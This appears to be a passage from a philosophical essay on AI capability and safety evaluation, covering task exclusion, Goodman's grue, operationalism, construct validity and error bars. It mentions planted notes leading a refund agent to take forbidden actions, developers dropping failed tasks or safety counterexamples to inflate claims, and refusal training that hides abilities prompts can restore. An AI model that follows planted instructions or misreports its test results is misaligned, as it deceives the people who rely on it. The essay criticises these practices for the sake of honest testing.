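Stegmüller answers Popper's followers by appealing to scientific practice. He writes that apparently no physicist has ever been willing to risk stating necessary and sufficient conditions for membership in a theory's domain, and that demanding such conditions would force science into an "extravagant rationality cliché".

As a historical claim, this is a guess supported by one example. Even if it is true, that people do something does not show that they should. Stegmüller could make a better argument from the success of physics. Physics is about as successful as any inquiry people have undertaken, so if a philosopher's rule forbids what physicists ordinarily do, the rule may well be at fault. This counts against requiring a complete definition of the domain. Newton could hardly have given one, and physics would probably have been worse off if he had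 waited until he could.

Physics may not owe its success to letting physicists withdraw cases. An astrologer does something similar when he sets aside each failed horoscope on the ground that the client's recorded birth time must have been slightly wrong. Particle mechanics, though, had an enormous number of successes outside of light, and a rival account of light had successes of its own. The evidence about light accumulated over decades from people who had no particular wish to protect Newton. A company that drops a task from its own results in the week before a launch can't claim the same advantages.

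Stegmüller's argument also allows a middle course, in which physicists leave the boundary of a domain vague but still commit themselves on particular cases. In 1838, François Arago proposed comparing the speed of light in air and in water to decide between the particle and wave theories of light, twelve years before Foucault made the measurement. Supporters of the particle theory therefore knew in advance which result would count against them, although nobody had defined the domain of mechanics.

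### What a withdrawn case may cost

A scientist who drops a case may give up on something the theory could have explained later. Caamaño-Alegre argues in *Making Sense of Non-Refuting Anomalies* that a theory's domain should not depend on scientists' arbitrary decisions. Under the paper's proposal, an unexplained case belongs to the domain if it can be described in the theory's vocabulary and either closely resembles the paradigmatic applications or has a close causal connection with them.

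The planets, for example, all orbit the sun in the same direction and nearly in the same plane. Newton's laws allow this, but they would also allow planets to orbit in different directions. Newton thought the pattern too orderly to be chance and attributed it to God. In 1796 Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested that the solar system began as a rotating cloud of gas, which cooled, shrank, spun faster and shed rings that became planets. His explanation used Newton's laws and added an assumption about how the system started. If astronomers had decided that mechanics did not need to explain the shared direction, they would have had less reason to look for such an explanation.

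Some cases turn out not to need such an explanation. Kepler tried to derive the spacing of the planets from the five regular solids, but Caamaño-Alegre notes that astronomers now regard those values as contingent. According to the paper, such contingent facts usually lack the required resemblance or causal connection. But a planet's distance from the sun seems about as similar to Newton's listed examples as its direction of travel does. Resemblance alone would have kept both in the domain, and only later work showed that one of them was worth keeping.

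Light's resemblance to the listed cases also counted in favour of keeping it in the theory's domain. A ray bounces off a mirror at the angle at which it arrived, much as a ball bounces off a wall. Physicists needed strong evidence to exclude light despite this likeness, and they had it. Without such evidence, likeness to the listed cases is a reason to keep a failed case in the domain. Similarly, if the fault in the bank's payments code shares the important features of most of the hundred software-repair tasks, the developer cannot fairly exclude it just because the model failed to repair it.

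Scientists can also keep a failed case in a theory's domain without claiming that the theory succeeds there. Suárez (2005), in *The Semantic View, Empirical Adequacy, and Application*, argues that people often apply theories to phenomena that give those theories no empirical support. A theory's domain of application is therefore usually larger than the domain in which it fits the facts. If scientists removed every failed case from the domain of application, every theory would work throughout its domain, so saying that a theory does so would be uninformative.

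Caamaño-Alegre separates several things that philosophers have called a theory's domain, and the distinction is useful for AI models too. A model solves only some of the tasks people have tried it on, and its developer may recommend it for yet another set. A buyer who reads "works on software repair" will think of the recommended tasks, but the developer can make the claim true by quietly limiting it to the tasks the model solves.

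### When the list is exact

Stegmüller protects the listed cases from removal. But Tuomela objects that Newton's list names only kinds of thing. If so, a physicist whose pendulum doesn't move as the theory predicts can say that it was never a true pendulum, which removes the failure while keeping "pendulums" on the list.

A developer cannot exclude the Postgres task after a model fails it, because the suite lists that task. The developer has more freedom with unlisted tasks. They might accept the bank's fault as software repair, then decide after the model fails that the fault is less like the listed tasks than it first seemed.

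An exact list of tasks doesn't end monster-barring, either. Someone who can't say that a failed task is missing from the list can still say that the task is defective. Sometimes it is, so people who run suites need a way to tell whether an exclusion is justified or just convenient.

### Testing an exclusion

The examples from physics and from Lakatos's classroom suggest four tests for excluding a failed case, though neither Stegmüller nor his critics were writing about AI. First, the reason for the exclusion should be independent of the result, so that it would convince somebody who had not seen the score. Maxwell's calculation, for example, came from electrical measurements and would have supported a wave theory of light even if nobody had tried to explain light with particle mechanics. Second, the rule should apply to passes and failures alike, as the rule about stretching polyhedra flat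 does.

The other two tests concern what people publish. Anyone who narrows a claim by excluding cases should say so, since Popper was right that a changed claim needs fresh testing. They should also keep the old score visible next to the new one. Stegmüller counted a withdrawn application as a refuted hypothesis, and readers can only do the same if the failure stays on record.

Here are two invented exclusions from the suite of 100 tasks on which a model scored 70. In the first, the model failed a task about rounding errors in an invoicing program. The grader accepts a repair only if the program prints an error message with one particular wording, which the prompt never mentions. This is an independent reason to exclude the task, because a tester can establish it without looking at the model's work, by checking that the grader rejects an expert's correct repair.

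The tester should then check the other 99 graders in the same way, including those for tasks the model passed. Suppose she finds three graders that reject correct repairs, all on tasks the model failed, and two that accept a patch that changes nothing, both on tasks the model passed. Without these five tasks, the score is 68 out of 95, or 71.6%. If she had removed only the three failures, it would have been 70 out of 97, or 72.2%. The difference is small, but checking graders only on failed tasks can never lower the score.

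Fixing rounding errors is still software repair, so removing the five tasks does not narrow the claim. The tester needs to publish the five removals, her reasons for them and the original score of 70 out of 100. Correcting the five graders and rescoring the tasks would be better still, because the suite would then lose no tasks.

In the other exclusion, the grader works and the model has failed the Postgres task. The developer removes the task, saying that trouble between a database and another service is "systems integration", not software repair, although nothing sets the task apart except that the model failed it. Delta did the same with the hollow cube.

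The developer could try to do better by stating a general rule, for example that the suite should leave out every fault that involves two programs communicating. Suppose the model passed three such tasks and failed five. The rule removes all eight, and the score becomes 67 out of 92, or 72.8%. The developer may now claim that the model repairs faults inside a single program at that rate, as long as it publishes both the narrower wording and the original score. This claim is reasonable, and some customers may find it more useful than the old one, but it is a different claim, and the model still scored 70% on the software-repair tasks that the developer first declared.

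In this second attempt, the developer thought of the rule after seeing the results, a weakness that the four tests do not fully catch. Many other rules would have sounded just as neutral, such as leaving out old programs, very large ones or those written in unusual languages. Someone who tries a dozen such rules will probably find one that raises the score, and can then apply it consistently.

A reason for removing failed cases can be acceptable even if people thought of it only after the failure. Physicists also withdrew light after the theory had failed on it, but by then they had new evidence. A developer can get new evidence too, by collecting single-program faults that played no part in choosing the rule and checking whether the model repairs about 73% of them. If it repairs 65%, the rule probably looked good partly because of luck.

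Excluding failed cases can do much more damage to a safety claim, because it can remove every counterexample. Removing a single failure from the software suite would have raised the score by less than one percentage point. In the earlier example of the refund agent, planted notes led it to take a forbidden action in 3 of 20 tests, which refuted the claim that such notes can never do so. Suppose the developer removes those three tests, arguing that no real attacker would write such clumsy notes. The agent then passes all 17 remaining tests, and the claim no longer has a counterexample. The developer may be right that the three notes were clumsy, but the same standard has to apply to the notes that the agent resisted. If those were just as clumsy, they have to be removed too, and there may be hardly any tests left to support the claim.

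## What a finite list of tasks leaves undetermined

A developer who keeps every task on the list, including the failures, still has to work out what the results imply about untried tasks. This is hard because the same observations can fit contradictory predictions, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955).

### Green and grue

Every emerald examined so far is green, so it seems reasonable to conclude that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented the word "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. If t is midnight tonight, every emerald examined so far is also grue. The same stones therefore fit the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue, which implies that the ones miners dig up tomorrow will be blue.

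The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that whether "grue" seems like an artificial word with a date hidden in it depends on which words a speaker starts with. Let "bleen" mean examined before t and blue, or otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as examined before t and grue, or otherwise bleen. The two vocabularies mirror each other exactly, so the form of the words can't show which of them to use for predictions.

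Goodman's own solution was to choose, between two hypotheses with equally good records, the one whose word is better entrenched through use in past predictions. People have made far more predictions with "green" than with "grue", so he chose the "green" hypothesis. This describes how people choose but doesn't prove that they choose correctly.

### Two descriptions of the same seventy passes

Suppose that all 100 programs in the software-repair tasks were public when the developer trained the model that passed 70 of them. The model might repair about 70% of software faults in general, or it might repair about 70% of faults in programs that were public when it was trained and hardly any in other programs. Both descriptions fit all the results, but they imply different success rates on the bank's payments code, which has never been public. Testing the model on a thousand more public programs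 would make the 70% figure more precise, but it wouldn't show which description is correct.

Reynolds gives a similar example from law. A model's correct answers might show general legal reasoning, skill at answering questions about a text it has been given, or familiarity with the sources the questions came from. All three explanations can fit every answer on the test and still predict different results when the model must find the current law for itself.

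When an AI model does well on a test, the true description of its ability is sometimes narrower than the one the test was meant to support. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) discusses two examples. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. McCoy and colleagues (2019) found that three shortcuts could explain most of this success, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect. Both models are old, but stronger models can also memorise answers.

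Entrenchment helps less here than it does with emeralds. "Can repair software" has worked well as a description of people, since an engineer who can fix a stranger's public program can usually fix her employer's private one. That gives little evidence about whether the two abilities go together in a language model. Treating the tasks as paradigmatic applications doesn't settle the matter either, because the list doesn't show whether the privacy of the bank's code matters.

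Testers learn more from tasks on which the two descriptions predict different results. A tester could write 50 new programs, plant a fault in each and keep them private. If the model repairs 34 of them, the narrow description is almost certainly wrong. But other narrow descriptions would still fit this result, for example that the model can repair only programs small enough for one tester to write. No finite set of tasks rules out all of them, so testers need some reason to take a few seriously and ignore the rest.

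### Letting the test define the capability

People can avoid the problem by claiming nothing beyond the test. The physicist Percy Bridgman took roughly this position about scientific concepts in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), and philosophers call it operationalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every existing gauge failed at them. He therefore had to ask what it meant to say the pressure had reached a certain level when nobody could measure it.

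Bridgman held that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" used to measure it. People measure a table with a ruler, but they measure the distance to the moon by timing light, so he concluded that these are strictly two concepts and ought to have two names. He also wanted scientists to specify their operations in detail, because any detail might matter. For example, he asked whether someone measuring a moving street car with a metre stick should run and jump on from behind or let the car pick her up in front. In AI testing, the details include the prompt, the tools, the time limit and the grader.

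The advantage of defining "software repair" as the score on a particular version of a suite, with a particular harness, is that two people who run it correctly can't disagree about what they measured. They can also test any new model on the same tasks.

If a capability is defined by the suite that measures it, every new suite measures a new capability. SWE-bench Verified and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* would measure two unrelated capabilities, and a developer who repaired ten broken graders would have created a third. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that operationalism would endlessly multiply concepts of length and temperature, when one of the aims of science is a simple and unified account of the world. Bridgman did let scientists use a single name for what two methods measure if the methods give the same numbers wherever both can be used. That condition may be too strict for task suites, since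 one suite can be harder than another. It might be fairer to require that the suites rank models in the same order.

Operationalism also makes it impossible for a test to be wrong, as the philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out. If a grader rejects correct repairs, those rejections are part of what "software repair" means, so nobody can call the task defective. Bridgman later admitted that his original statement went too far. Many psychologists kept a milder version, in which an operational definition is a provisional guide to using a concept and can be replaced by a better one.

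The bank has learned nothing about its payments code. Measuring length is useful because length is connected to many other things. If a table is 80 centimetres wide, for example, we can predict that it will fit through a 90-centimetre door without trying it. A score on a task suite needs similar connections before the bank can use it to know what to expect with that code.

### Three accounts of what a score measures

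Psychologists have argued about such connections since the 1950s, because nobody can observe reasoning or intelligence directly. They call attributes like these constructs. Salaudeen and colleagues contrast constructs with criteria, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of lawful relations to other constructs and to observations. A theory of reasoning might imply, for example, that people who reason well also tend to have good working memory. If scores on a reasoning test follow the relations in the network, that is evidence the test measures reasoning.

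Samuel Messick and Michael Kane shifted attention from the test to what people do with its scores. On their view, someone who uses a score should write out the steps that lead from it to a conclusion or decision, then give evidence for each. A score can therefore be valid for one purpose but not another.

Denny Borsboom and two colleagues (2004) proposed that a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer measures temperature because heat makes the mercury rise. A calendar predicts temperature fairly well but doesn't measure it, because temperature has no effect on the date.

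Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account of construct validity suits language models best. The causal view requires that reasoning exist inside the model, and it is unclear what that would mean beyond the model behaving as if it reasons. Researchers who study model internals have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. Messick and Kane's account avoids this difficulty, but Freiesleben thinks it does too little to help define reasoning. The definition matters because people who hear that a model reasons well will assume the same things about it as they would about a person, including that it has abilities nobody tested.

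Freiesleben would have researchers draw up the network before they write any tasks. They could begin with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which puts narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, at the lowest level, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them, and a general ability factor at the top. Researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task and combine several of them into a reasoning score. They would then check, across many models, whether reasoning scores rise with working-memory scores and are unrelated to emotional intelligence, as the network predicts. If the results don't fit, researchers must change either the benchmarks or the network, and changing the network would change what "reasoning" means. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers are only beginning to check carefully what their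 benchmarks measure.

This would make it harder to choose convenient tasks. If the network includes planning as part of reasoning, a developer whose model plans badly can't leave planning out unnoticed. But software repair has no established network, and the one for human reasoning may not fit AI models. Reynolds cites a study by Ilić and Gignac (2024) of 591 models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, but the researchers couldn't interpret the narrower groups of abilities they also found. In Krakauer's (2026) preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation between models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived.

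Reynolds defends the argument-based account by narrowing its scope. A law firm can find out whether a product's memos are good enough without deciding whether the model inside it reasons. Even if a network showed that a benchmark measures reasoning, the firm still wouldn't know whether the finished product works or whether its own lawyers catch the mistakes.

Reynolds also cites an experiment showing that correlations between tests can be a poor guide to behaviour. Jung and colleagues (2026) gave language models psychological tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores correlated with one another much as the theory predicts, for example at 0.47 between sexism and racism. Yet they did not correctly rank the models by their behaviour in related tasks, and for sexism and racism the ranking by score ran opposite to the ranking by behaviour. Freiesleben could reply that such behaviour belongs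 in the network too, so these tests failed. That seems right, but then most of the evidence about whether a test is valid comes from observed behaviour rather than from correlations with other tests.

Kane and Freiesleben disagree less than it first appears. Kane accepts that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network, and Freiesleben expects the argument-based account to become more useful once researchers have better theories of what models can do. A developer who claims that a model "reasons" should explain what that word means. If the claim is that the model closes 70% of a bank's tickets, a fair sample of those tickets would be more useful than a theory.

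### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin start from ordinary statements that someone can do something. One success doesn't make such a statement true. A program that ignores its prompt and prints random text could by chance print a correct repair for the Postgres fault, but nobody would say it can repair software. One failure doesn't make the statement false either, because a bad prompt can hide an ability.

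They think most AI researchers therefore assume that a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under some set of conditions, such as a particular prompt and set of tools. They object with the example of an imaginary man called Kevin, who always sorts Ming vases from forgeries correctly. He may have seen these vases before and memorised the answers, or he may be separating worn vases from well-preserved ones, and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Similarly, a model told to answer 57 to everything will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything.

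They propose that a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. A model "tries" in this sense when its output is best explained as directed at doing that thing, which doesn't require it to have intentions. Testers can check whether a model is trying by changing the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model that always answers 57 fails the first check.

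On this analysis, the most useful tasks are those where a model that does what is claimed gets a different result from one that only appears to. For the Postgres task, a tester could rename the files and reword the message without changing the fault. A model that can repair the fault should still succeed. The tester could then change the program so that the same symptoms have a different cause, and a model that had memorised the original patch would fail. Since many patches can be correct, she would have to compare how the patched programs behave, not the text of the patches.

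The tester still has to decide which changes should make no difference. If the claim is about software in general, it shouldn't matter whether a program is public, but if the claim is only about public programs, private ones are irrelevant. Harding and Sharadin's analysis can test a description only after somebody has chosen what the claim is about and what counts as success. The analysis also allows for abilities that hold only in a particular setting. For example, an auctioneer who sells only vases that Kevin has memorised can rely on him, even though Kevin can't detect forgeries in general.

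Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, testers discard results where the model wasn't trying, which can remove failures from the score. Suppose a model repairs 70 of 100 faults, all in real attempts, but in 20 of its 30 failures it writes a patch that has nothing to do with the fault. Discarding those 20 raises its score to 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. That may be a fair measure of how well the model does when it tries, but 30 of the 100 faults are still unrepaired. Harding and Sharadin require testers to fix the check for trying in advance, and they warn against broad claims about models that try on only a narrow range of tasks.

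The distinction between being able to do a task and trying to do it is more useful for safety claims. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries. The ability usually remains, because a cleverly written prompt or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot help build a weapon. In an evaluation meant to rule out an ability, the relevant tasks are those that testers got the model to really attempt.

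The product around the model matters too. If a filter blocked every harmful answer, the product couldn't give one, though the model inside it still could. A harder case is a model trained so well that no prompt gets it to try to give a harmful answer. It seems to have lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem and suggest also requiring that some action available to the model would lead to success.

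### From a benchmark score to a lawyer's memo

Organisations usually draw several inferences from a score. In a worked example from Reynolds, an employment-law group in Ontario is considering a product built on a model that did well on legal questions. The product takes a lawyer's request, searches a legal database and drafts a one-page memo, which a lawyer checks line by line. The group's case for using it could rest on three inferences, any of which could be wrong: that the model is good at law, that its drafts will therefore be good, and that the checked memos will therefore be good enough to use.

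Reynolds proposes an audit that begins by describing each study, and each intended use, in five fields. For the law firm they look like this:

| Field | Developer's benchmark | Law firm's use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One build of the model | The model with its prompts, database and review procedure |
| Population | Questions written to the benchmark's templates | Logged requests of two specified kinds |
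| Conditions | A set prompt and supplied texts | The firm's own database and review instructions |
| Outcome | Whether the answer is correct | Whether the final memo has a substantive defect |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

Both columns concern "legal tasks", but every entry differs, and each difference needs separate evidence. The population field must contain a rule for which cases count, so a list of a hundred tasks is not enough on its own.

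The audit's main principle is that two well-supported inferences don't necessarily make a well-supported chain. Reynolds writes this as Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁), where Warr means that an inference has enough support for its intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making the first inference and then the second.

Two studies can both report good results and miss the same serious error. Suppose one finds that a model correctly answers 90% of questions about texts it has been given, and another finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a product's drafts. Neither study measures how often the product overlooks a crucial case. If it does so in 20% of its searches, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos will be seriously defective.

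Something similar happened with real products. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false answers, or answers that their cited sources don't support) because the tools drew on trusted legal databases. Reynolds reports that Magesh and colleagues (2025) found the companies had given no empirical evidence for these claims. When the researchers tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. These figures are for the versions tested and may be out of date. The companies' inference was bad in any case, because a reliable database doesn't guarantee that a model will find the right case in it or describe that case correctly.

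A chain can also fail when the fields match perfectly. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft is defective, and Z whether the memo is still defective after review. To predict final defects from the benchmark score, the firm needs

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B),

where the sum runs over defective and sound drafts. One study might estimate P(D | B), how often systems with a given score produce defective drafts. Another might estimate P(Z | D), how often a defect survives review. But the formula requires P(Z | D, B), the survival rate for systems with that particular score. The firm can safely use P(Z | D) instead if Z is independent of B given D. This means that once someone knows whether a draft is defective, the system's benchmark score tells them nothing more about the final memo.

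That condition fails in the following invented case. Two systems each draft 100 memos. The one with the higher benchmark score produces 10 defective drafts, and the other produces 40. Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%, and never introduce new ones. Applying the 90% to both systems gives an expected 1 defective memo from the high scorer and 4 from the low scorer. But suppose the low scorer mostly invents citations, which are easy to spot, while the high scorer mostly leaves out important cases. Reviewers catch 39 of the low scorer's 40 defects and only 6 of the high scorer's 10. The high scorer then has 4 defective memos and the low scorer has 1, so the firm would have bought the wrong system. Both studies were accurate, but the review study reported only an average, and the firm needed the results for each system or each kind of defect.

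The firm can avoid the whole chain by testing the product on its own requests. In Reynolds's design, the firm develops its prompts and scoring rules on old files, then tests the product on later, untouched files. The firm takes 200 requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice a dismissed employee should get. Before the product runs, two lawyers independently list the cases each memo must cite, so the product's search results can't influence the standard. A memo is defective if it omits any of these cases, cites something that can't be found, or cites a passage that doesn't support the point.

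The firm decides beforehand to accept a defect rate of up to 3% after review. A kind of request passes if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its defect rate is below 3% and no untraceable citation remains. It fails if the corresponding lower bound is above 3% or an untraceable citation remains. Otherwise, the result is unresolved.

Reynolds made up the results to show how the audit works. For termination clauses, 38 drafts have defects before review and 1 does after. The upper bound on the defect rate after review is 2.35%, so this use passes. For notice periods, 52 drafts have defects before review and 18 do after. The lower bound is 5.9% and two citations remain untraceable, so this use fails. If the firm had combined the results for both uses, it would have seen 19 defective memos in 400, or 4.75%, and might have rejected a product that was good enough for half of its intended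 work.

The firm also repeats the test with irrelevant but similar-looking cases placed near the top of the search results. This time, two termination memos are defective instead of one. That raises the upper bound to 3.11%, so the result is unresolved, and the firm needs more test cases before it can say that the product works despite such distractions.

None of this shows that the developer's benchmark predicts defects. The firm tested one product on all 400 requests, so its single benchmark score can't explain why some memos were defective and others weren't. To test whether scores predict defects, the firm would have to run several systems on the same requests.

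Reynolds doesn't claim to have solved Goodman's riddle. The 200 termination requests also fit the hypothesis that the product works only on the kinds of clauses that courts had already ruled on when those files were opened. A lawyer who knows that an important appeal is pending would think of that possibility and retest the product after the ruling, but someone who had only the five fields and the 200 results might not.

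## What the mathematics of sampling and selection allows

In the legal example from Reynolds, the firm accepted one use of its product because only one of 200 memos was defective, which put the defect rate below 3% with 95% confidence. Such a bound assumes that the tested cases are a random sample from a larger collection. If they are, we can calculate how far the sample's score is likely to be from the rate in the whole collection. We can also calculate how misleading a score can become when someone picks the cases, or picks among the results, after seeing how they turned out.

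### How precise is a pass rate?

Suppose a tester draws n tasks at random and independently, and a model passes a share p of them. The standard error of the pass rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error is roughly how far the pass rate in a random sample of tasks typically falls from the rate in the whole collection. About 95% of samples have a pass rate within 1.96 standard errors of the collection's rate. For the model that passed 70 of 100 software-repair tasks, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks.

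The formula assumes that the tasks are unrelated, but suite makers often write them in families. Imagine a suite of 200 tasks in 10 families of 20, where each family comes from one code repository, and a model that passes half of them. The formula gives a standard error of 3.5 points. But a model that can find its way around a repository for one task will probably do better on the next one too. Say the correlation within families is 0.2, which at this pass rate means that passing one task raises the chance of passing another in the same family from 50% to 60%. Statisticians then multiply the variance, which is the square of the standard error, by

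1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation. Here that is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the standard error grows by a factor of √4.8, to about 7.7 points. The 200 tasks are worth only as much as 200 / 4.8, or about 42, independent ones. The 95% interval widens from 43–57% to 35–65%.

Writing more tasks for the same ten repositories would hardly help. Even with unlimited tasks for each, the standard error would still be about 7.1 points, because the sample would still contain only ten repositories. Spreading the original 200 tasks over 40 repositories, with five in each, would reduce it to 4.7 points.

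In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the correction for results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats the same school mathematics problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. A reader who knows only the average can't make this correction, because it requires the result on every task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing those results by default. The paper's public archive already holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, so this is at least feasible.

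The formula also fails on small suites. If a model passes all 20 tasks in a suite, p(1 − p) is zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the model might fail other tasks of the same kind. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods, such as the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from about 84% to 100%. In the paper's simulations with 100 independent tasks, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The usual correction for families also performed badly with little data, so even the 35–65% interval is probably too narrow for a suite with only ten repositories.

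Testers can compare two models more precisely than these intervals suggest if both attempt the same tasks. Suppose one model passes 70 of 100 tasks and the other passes 62. Treating the scores as separate samples gives a standard error of 6.7 points for the difference, so the 8-point lead could easily be luck. But suppose the models get the same result on 88 tasks, while the first alone passes 10 and the second alone passes 2. Most of the uncertainty about which tasks were drawn cancels out, so the standard error falls to 3.4 points and luck becomes a much less likely explanation.

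### A sample of what?

The formula uses only p and n, so it gives a standard error however the tasks were chosen. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* received about 2.4 million replies to a poll and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt in the presidential election. For that many replies the formula gives a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, but Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. The magazine had taken many of its names from telephone directories and car registrations, which left out a lot of poorer voters, and the people who replied also differed from those who didn't.

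Miller supposes that a benchmark's questions come from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. If a suite has a sampling frame, this population is fairly concrete. For example, the makers might list every fault reported in certain repositories during 2026 and draw 200 at random. The error bar would then describe the model's success rate on that list. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, whose final selection favoured difficult tasks, the population is roughly all the tasks the engineers would have written and kept if they had gone on forever, so a bank can't easily tell whether a fault in its payments system belongs to it.

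People who quote a score may also mean only the tasks in the suite. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy has a smaller error because it doesn't have to account for chance in which questions were drawn. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, a public summary of the work. Someone who treats the suite as a definition may report the smaller error, but any claim about the bank requires the larger one and a reason to think that the bank's tasks belong to the population.

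### Declaring what may vary

An evaluation score could have been different with a stricter grader or a better run, as well as with other tasks. Psychologists developed generalizability theory to handle several such sources of variation at once. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains it as a way to find out how far a score from one set of conditions holds across others that the researcher would have accepted equally well. The researcher must therefore declare which conditions those are.

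The theory calls each source of variation a facet. Researchers first run a study to estimate how much variance each facet contributes, then use the estimates to predict the error of other designs. For the suite with ten families, suppose the variance in individual results consists of 0.05 from families, 0.12 from tasks within families and 0.08 from runs. Suppose also that graders differ in strictness, which moves the whole score up or down by a typical 4 points and so adds a variance of 0.04², or 0.0016. If these sources don't interact, the variance of the average score is

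0.05/F + 0.12/T + 0.08/(T × R) + 0.0016/G,

for F families, T tasks in total, R runs per task and G graders who each mark every run.

| Design | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 families of 20 tasks, one run, one grader | 8.7 |
| The same, with five runs per task | 8.5 |
| 10 families of 40 tasks, one run, one grader | 8.4 |
| 10 families of 20 tasks, one run, four graders | 8.0 |
| 20 families of 10 tasks, one run, one grader | 7.1 |

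Spreading the same number of tasks across ten more repositories improves the estimate considerably. Running every task five times barely improves it and takes five times as much compute.

The declared conditions affect the error as much as the design does. In the first design, the error is 8.7 points if other graders, tasks and families would have been equally acceptable. A tester who wants to know only what this grader would award can drop the grader term, leaving 7.7 points. The error falls to 3.2 points if she also cares only about these ten repositories, and to 2.0 if she cares only about these 200 tasks. All four figures are correct for the same score of 50%, so an error bar is hard to interpret unless the tester states which conditions it assumes.

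Grader variation can be much larger than in this example. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used three language models to judge 141 model responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Across that analysis and one of political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that included the other sources of variation.

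A judge may also favour particular systems, and more tasks can't correct for that. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine judges score 42 systems on several benchmarks and calculated the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variance that reflects real differences between systems. With one judge and an unlimited number of tasks, reliability approaches

σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)),

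where the last term measures how much judges disagree about which systems are better. For MT-Bench, an older chat benchmark, this limit was 0.60 when all nine judges counted as acceptable, and 0.80 when only the six current ones did. So even the reliability of a benchmark depends on which judges its makers would have accepted. The limit rose to 0.986 when judges compared pairs of answers instead of giving each one a mark, although a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

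Readers often can't estimate the grader term themselves. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers about evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban picked the papers to cover known problems, so the share across all papers may differ.

### What a clean safety test establishes

A safety test often ends with no failures at all, which is where the ordinary formula misleads most, since it gives an error of zero. A better bound comes from asking how high the failure rate could be without making a clean result surprising. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

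n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 100 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%, and after 300, below 1%. The refund agent allowed no over-limit refunds in 25 forced attempts. The 3/n approximation puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 12%, and the exact calculation gives 11.3%. The 13.7% quoted earlier comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly more conservative.

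A failure rate limit of 1% may still be far too high. At that rate, a system that handles a million requests a day could fail 10,000 times a day. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a million requests, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 300 clean trials consist of ten scenarios, each in 30 wordings, and the agent responds the same way to every wording of a scenario. The tester then effectively has ten trials, and the limit is 26% rather than 1%.

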